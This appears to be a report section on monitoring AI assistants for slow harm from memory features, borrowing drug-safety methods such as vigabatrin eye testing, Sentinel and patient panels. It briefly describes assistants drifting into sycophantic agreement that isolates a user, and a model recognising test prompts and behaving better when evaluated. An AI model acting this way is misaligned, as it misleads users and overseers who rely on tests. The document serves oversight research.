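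The original vigabatrin study found visual field loss in 0.4 patients per 1,000. Wilton (1999), in *Interim report on the incidence of visual field defects in patients*, went back to the GPs of 7,228 patients who had taken the drug for at least six months. GPs returned 94 per cent of the forms, though a quarter of those contained no clinical data. At that stage, eye tests had confirmed 12 cases, 10 of them probably or possibly due to the drug. Testing patients directly produced a far higher figure:

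| How researchers looked | Patients with visual field loss per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Original questionnaires to GPs | 0.4 |
| Questionnaires about patients treated for at least six months, with eye tests to confirm cases | 2.0 |
| Visual field tests in a survey of 335 patients | 310 |

Wilton was still checking other possible cases. Even if all 77 had proved real, the rate would have been only about 16 per 1,000, and the survey found 19 times as many.

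The Royal College advised testing before treatment, every six months for five years, and then yearly if no loss had appeared. However, about a fifth of adults with epilepsy cannot do the automated test reliably, and the College knew of no good evidence that intervening before symptoms appear improves outcomes. The results still help patients decide whether to keep taking the drug.

The man with the AI assistant is in much the same position as these patients, because he cannot see what the assistant has stopped telling him. Interviewing him may reveal changes in his life, but someone would have to test the assistant to find out how its replies had changed.

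### Labels, registries and insurance claims

In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) tested whether the black triangle increases reporting. They compared reports on 11 substances in the years before and after each joined the European list of medicines that carry the triangle. None showed an immediate rise. Reports rose gradually for two of the five new substances, by 10 and 13 per cent a month, and fell for three of the six substances listed because regulators had ordered a safety study.

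One of the increases is fairly persuasive because the same substance, denosumab, was sold under two brands. Reports rose for the brand on the list and stayed level for the other. A label is easy to add, but in a separate survey only 37 per cent of people who had reported a reaction to a listed product said its status had influenced them. A similar label on a new memory feature might encourage users to report a problem they already suspected, but the man did not suspect one.

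A **patient registry** instead follows people who have a particular disease or treatment. The American programme for clozapine, an antipsychotic that can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells, was similar, and from 2015 it required regular blood counts and a record of the results. Such testing can catch a problem before the patient feels ill, but it burdens every patient and clinic. The FDA re-evaluated the programme and ended it in June 2025. AI providers already have some of the data a registry needs, because their accounts show when each person started and which features they use. They lack reliable information about what happened to those people.

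The FDA's Sentinel System gets its information from health insurance claims. It covered 128.7 million actively enrolled people by April 2024, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). The data comes from several organisations in a common format, so the same program can analyse all of it.

Sentinel can measure slow harms that are too rare for one doctor to recognise. After earlier studies linked the blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide to skin cancer, FDA compared people taking it with people taking another type of blood pressure drug. FDA (2020) reported about one additional case of squamous cell skin cancer a year for every 16,000 patients, and changed the label. The Sentinel Initiative adds that the increased risk was mainly in white patients who had taken large total doses.

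However, insurance claims often lack clinical detail. Sentinel System (2024) cites a review of 330 safety concerns from 2016 to 2021, in which FDA judged Sentinel insufficient for 197 and used it to evaluate the other 133. According to Maro, Nguyen and colleagues, FDA had closed 54 of those 133 with a regulatory decision.

Health records are also better for testing a suspicion than for producing one. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (Norén, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of more than 2,400 drug safety signals. Only 2.9 per cent were based on epidemiological data, and most of those had first appeared in another source, such as case reports or trials. In a pilot study of British GP records, researchers reviewed about 500 statistical signals, dismissed more than 400, and found no new adverse reactions. Active surveillance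 of AI products would therefore still need spontaneous reports to suggest what to look for.

### Asking users on a schedule

Prescription-event monitoring works without anyone suspecting the drug, and a questionnaire for AI users could do the same. The man would have answered a general check-in with enthusiasm, so the questions should ask about events:

- How many friends or relatives did you speak to last week?
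- Have you stopped speaking to anyone since the last questionnaire?
- When did the assistant last disagree with you about something important?

In January, the man would have counted his sister among the people he spoke to. In August, he could have reported that he had stopped speaking to her without connecting this to the assistant. One such answer means little, but if estrangement became more common with each quarter of use, it would deserve investigation even without complaints.

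The questions would miss a change that had not yet affected his life, and he might not remember when the assistant last disagreed with him. They would also miss people who did not reply. In the Netherlands, researchers recruit first-time users of a medicine through pharmacies and send them online questionnaires at set times. *Intensive monitoring of duloxetine*, their study of an antidepressant, reached only 3.5 per cent of patients receiving a first prescription. Participants in such studies tend to be younger than non-participants.

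To limit the burden, an independent body could ask a random sample of users three or four questions every three months. The provider would have to deliver the invitations, but it should not see individual answers. If a user reported falling out with his family, the assistant might use that in conversation, and the company could use it to sell him companionship.

### Following a panel from first use

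A panel would follow the same consenting people from their first day of use. They would answer questionnaires and let researchers see their hours of use, memory settings and model versions. Researchers could then group the results by time since first use to reveal increases that monthly totals can hide.

The panel would also give results sooner than the news does. In Abraham and colleagues' data on self-driving cars, incident reports were delayed by an average of 170 days. With a questionnaire every three months, researchers would usually learn of a change within about half that time.

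The study by Jain and colleagues gives some idea of what a panel would involve, although it used a chatbot built for research and lasted only two weeks. More than 500 people completed the screening survey, and the researchers invited 80. Of these, 50 consented, 44 completed the final survey and 38 passed its attention checks. Each received $75. Participants could delete any exchange from the study, but only six did, removing 14 queries. This suggests that researchers can offer a privacy control without ruining the data, though some people may have taken their most private questions to another chatbot.

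Keeping people in the study for a year would be harder. If 5 per cent left each month, 46 per cent would have left by the end of the year. Researchers should also keep contacting participants who stop using the assistant.

A panel of 10,000 users, about the size of a typical prescription-event study, would include around 20 cases a year of a harm affecting one user in 500. It would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including one case of a harm affecting one in 100,000. Spontaneous reports would remain the better way to learn about harms that rare.

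If the assistant had ten million users, the man would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on such a panel. The panel could still help him if it revealed the same pattern in other people early enough for the provider to change how the assistant uses its notes.

### Testing copies of the assistant's memory

The closest equivalent of vigabatrin's eye test would be to send the assistant the same test prompts every few months and see whether its replies had changed. It could work like this:

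1. When a panel member joins, software copies the assistant's notes about them, and it makes a new copy every two or three months.
2. It loads each copy into a separate session and sends the same prompts many times. The session cannot add anything to the user's real notes.
3. It sends the prompts to the same model without any notes.
4. Another model scores the replies, and people check a sample of the scores.
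5. The software deletes the copy, unless the user has agreed to keep it, and passes on only the scores.

Suppose one prompt says that money has disappeared from the user's account and asks whether someone they know took it. The invented percentages below show how often the reply offers an ordinary explanation.

| | January | March | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the man's notes | 95% | 80% | 45% | 30% |
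| Without notes | 95% | 94% | 95% | 80% |
| Difference in percentage points | 0 | 14 | 50 | 50 |

By May, his notes have made the assistant much less likely to offer an ordinary explanation. The replies get worse again by August, but by the same amount with or without his notes, which points to a provider update since May. These comparisons don't require the man to notice or report anything.

Testing 20 prompts ten times each for 10,000 panel members, both with and without notes, would need four million replies per round. That is a modest load for a product with ten million users.

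Existing research supports the basic comparison. Jain and colleagues compared answers with and without real users' histories, and Hu and colleagues did the same with scripted users. Some of Hu and colleagues' questions tested whether a model automatically took the user's side in moral or social disputes. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting this was 83 out of 100 without memory and between 43 and 51 with memory. Neither study repeated its comparison over months as a real person's notes accumulated.

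The choice of prompts matters because an assistant may retrieve its notes only when they seem relevant. Similarly, a standard test missed visual field loss in some patients taking vigabatrin because it examined only the central 30 degrees. A good set of prompts would cover money, health, work and relationships, as well as subjects unrelated to the notes. It would still miss unusual beliefs. If the product trained the model individually for each user, the software would also have to copy that user's version of the model.

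Researchers would still need the questionnaires to learn whether people's lives had also changed. Replaying the man's own messages would give better evidence about his case.

A model might also recognise the prompts as tests and behave better than usual. Fixed prompts make this more likely because they can end up in training data, and a provider could train its model to pass them. Researchers could reduce this risk by keeping a large pool of prompts secret, writing them like ordinary messages and rewording them each time. They could then compare the results with excerpts from panel members' real chats. If the assistant disagreed more readily in the tests than in the chats, the tests would be underestimating the problem.

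A session without notes may look more like a test than one full of personal details, which could exaggerate the effect of the notes. Researchers could add a comparison using harmless invented notes of about the same length. This would also help separate the effect of the notes' content from that of longer input, which increased agreement in some of the models Jain and colleagues tested.

The notes are private, and only the provider can run its model with them. But a provider that wrote the prompts and scored the replies would be evaluating its own product. Building on the idea of Sentinel's common data format, an independent body could write one testing program for several providers to run on their own systems. Each provider would return totals for groups of users, and auditors could rerun a sample with the users' permission. The man's notes would never have to leave the provider, and the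 auditors would need to read them only if a score looked wrong.

### Turning memory off for some users

Testing copies with and without notes would show how memory changes the assistant's replies. To find out how it affects people, researchers would have to randomly assign volunteers to have memory on or off.

Zhao and colleagues' trial showed that some ChatGPT users will accept random assignment even if it means giving up AI assistants for two weeks. They would give up less if only the memory were turned off.

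Providers could do this when they introduce a new memory feature by randomly choosing which volunteers get it first. Segec and colleagues suggest something similar for drug labels, with different regions adopting them at different times. The comparison would end once everyone had the feature, so to detect a harm that takes eight months to develop, providers would have to make the second group wait at least that long.

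The groups would also have to be large. Suppose 1 per cent of people using the product without its memory feature, and 2 per cent of those using it with memory, fall out with a close relative during the year. A trial would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, it would need about 23,500 in each.

Participants would have to know that memory was off, partly because someone might otherwise assume the assistant remembered their allergy. Knowing this could influence their answers. They should be free to turn memory back on, but researchers should still count them in their original group. Otherwise the comparison would leave out the people who missed the feature most.

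A comparison of this kind also misses faults that both groups share. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered questions that tempted it to confirm things the user had never told it. It scored between 14 and 17 out of 100 with memory and only 26 without. The difference of about 10 points doesn't show how badly the model did either way.

The provider would have to switch the settings, but outside researchers should assign the groups and publish their plan before seeing the results. A company that could choose its measure of harm afterwards might pick one that showed no difference.

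### Flags that invite a report

Automated monitoring is already common in deployed AI services, though mostly to detect problems other than slow drift. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. They found that people, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other services.

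This is good evidence that providers should keep a way for people to report problems, but it is much weaker evidence about behavioural harm. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, 49.8 per cent involved degraded performance, such as delays or failing servers, and 35.7 per cent involved failed deployments. Only 14.5 per cent involved bad output or faulty content filters. The 38.3 per cent is also a share of the incidents that people or monitors detected, so it cannot be used to estimate how many went unnoticed.

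The monitors themselves would not have caught the man's case. In one example, a monitor raised an alarm if more than 4 per cent of calls to a service failed within an hour, but all of his conversations worked.

Software could compare the assistant's early and recent replies on similar subjects. If it found a large change, it could show the user one of each side by side, ask whether they wanted the change and offer to send a report. In March, the man might still have had enough doubt to take the comparison seriously. By August, he might have decided that his former colleague had tampered with the assistant too. The software would therefore need to show the comparison early, when the evidence was weaker and false alarms were more likely.

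False alarms could easily outnumber correct flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users have an assistant that has drifted, and the software flags 80 of them but also 5 per cent of the other 9,900 users. That would produce 495 false alarms, and only 14 per cent of the flags would be correct. If the software retested the flagged cases with different prompts, and its errors were unrelated to those in the first test, 64 correct flags and about 25 false ones would remain. About 72 per cent would then be correct, but the second test would miss 16 of the 80 real cases found by the first. The Royal College recommended a similar precaution for vigabatrin: repeating the eye test within a month before considering whether to stop the drug.

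Deployed monitors make mistakes even on simpler problems. In Microsoft's AI services, 11.0 per cent of the incidents raised by monitors were false alarms, compared with 6.6 per cent of those reported by people. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts also create a heavy workload for the staff who check them. Asking the user to judge the change would reduce that workload, but it would give the final say to someone whose judgement the assistant may have affected.

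Jain and colleagues suggest that models may be able to detect when they are mirroring a user. A separate model that could not see the user's notes would be safer, since the notes might influence its judgement too. The provider holds the conversations, so it would have to run this model. An independent body should set the threshold for flagging a conversation and receive the number of flags, including those that users dismissed. If users dismissed more flags the longer they had been using the product, that could be a warning even if nobody sent a report.

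### Comparing the features

The table also includes two features from aviation and AI research: confidential reports from people with relevant expertise and dated copies of notes for replaying conversations. "Partly" means a feature helps only some users or solves only part of the problem.

| Feature | Noticing | Reporting | Comparing | Dating | Judging cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
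| Label on new memory features | No | Partly | No | No | No | Mixed for drugs |
| Confidential expert reports | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Shown for aviation, only argued for AI |
| Scheduled questions | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Shown for drugs, but questionnaires missed most vigabatrin damage |
| Panel from first use | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Shown for drugs, tried for AI over short periods |
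| Tests on copies of memory | Yes, for changes in replies | Yes, because no report is needed | Yes | Yes | Partly | Shown for AI in single comparisons, only argued for repeated tests over months |
| Random group with memory off | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, for groups of users | Random assignment shown for AI by removing the whole assistant, only argued for memory alone |
| Flags that invite a report | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Monitors shown for AI service failures, only argued for drift |
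| Dated notes for replay | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Comparisons with and without history shown for AI, only argued for investigating incidents |
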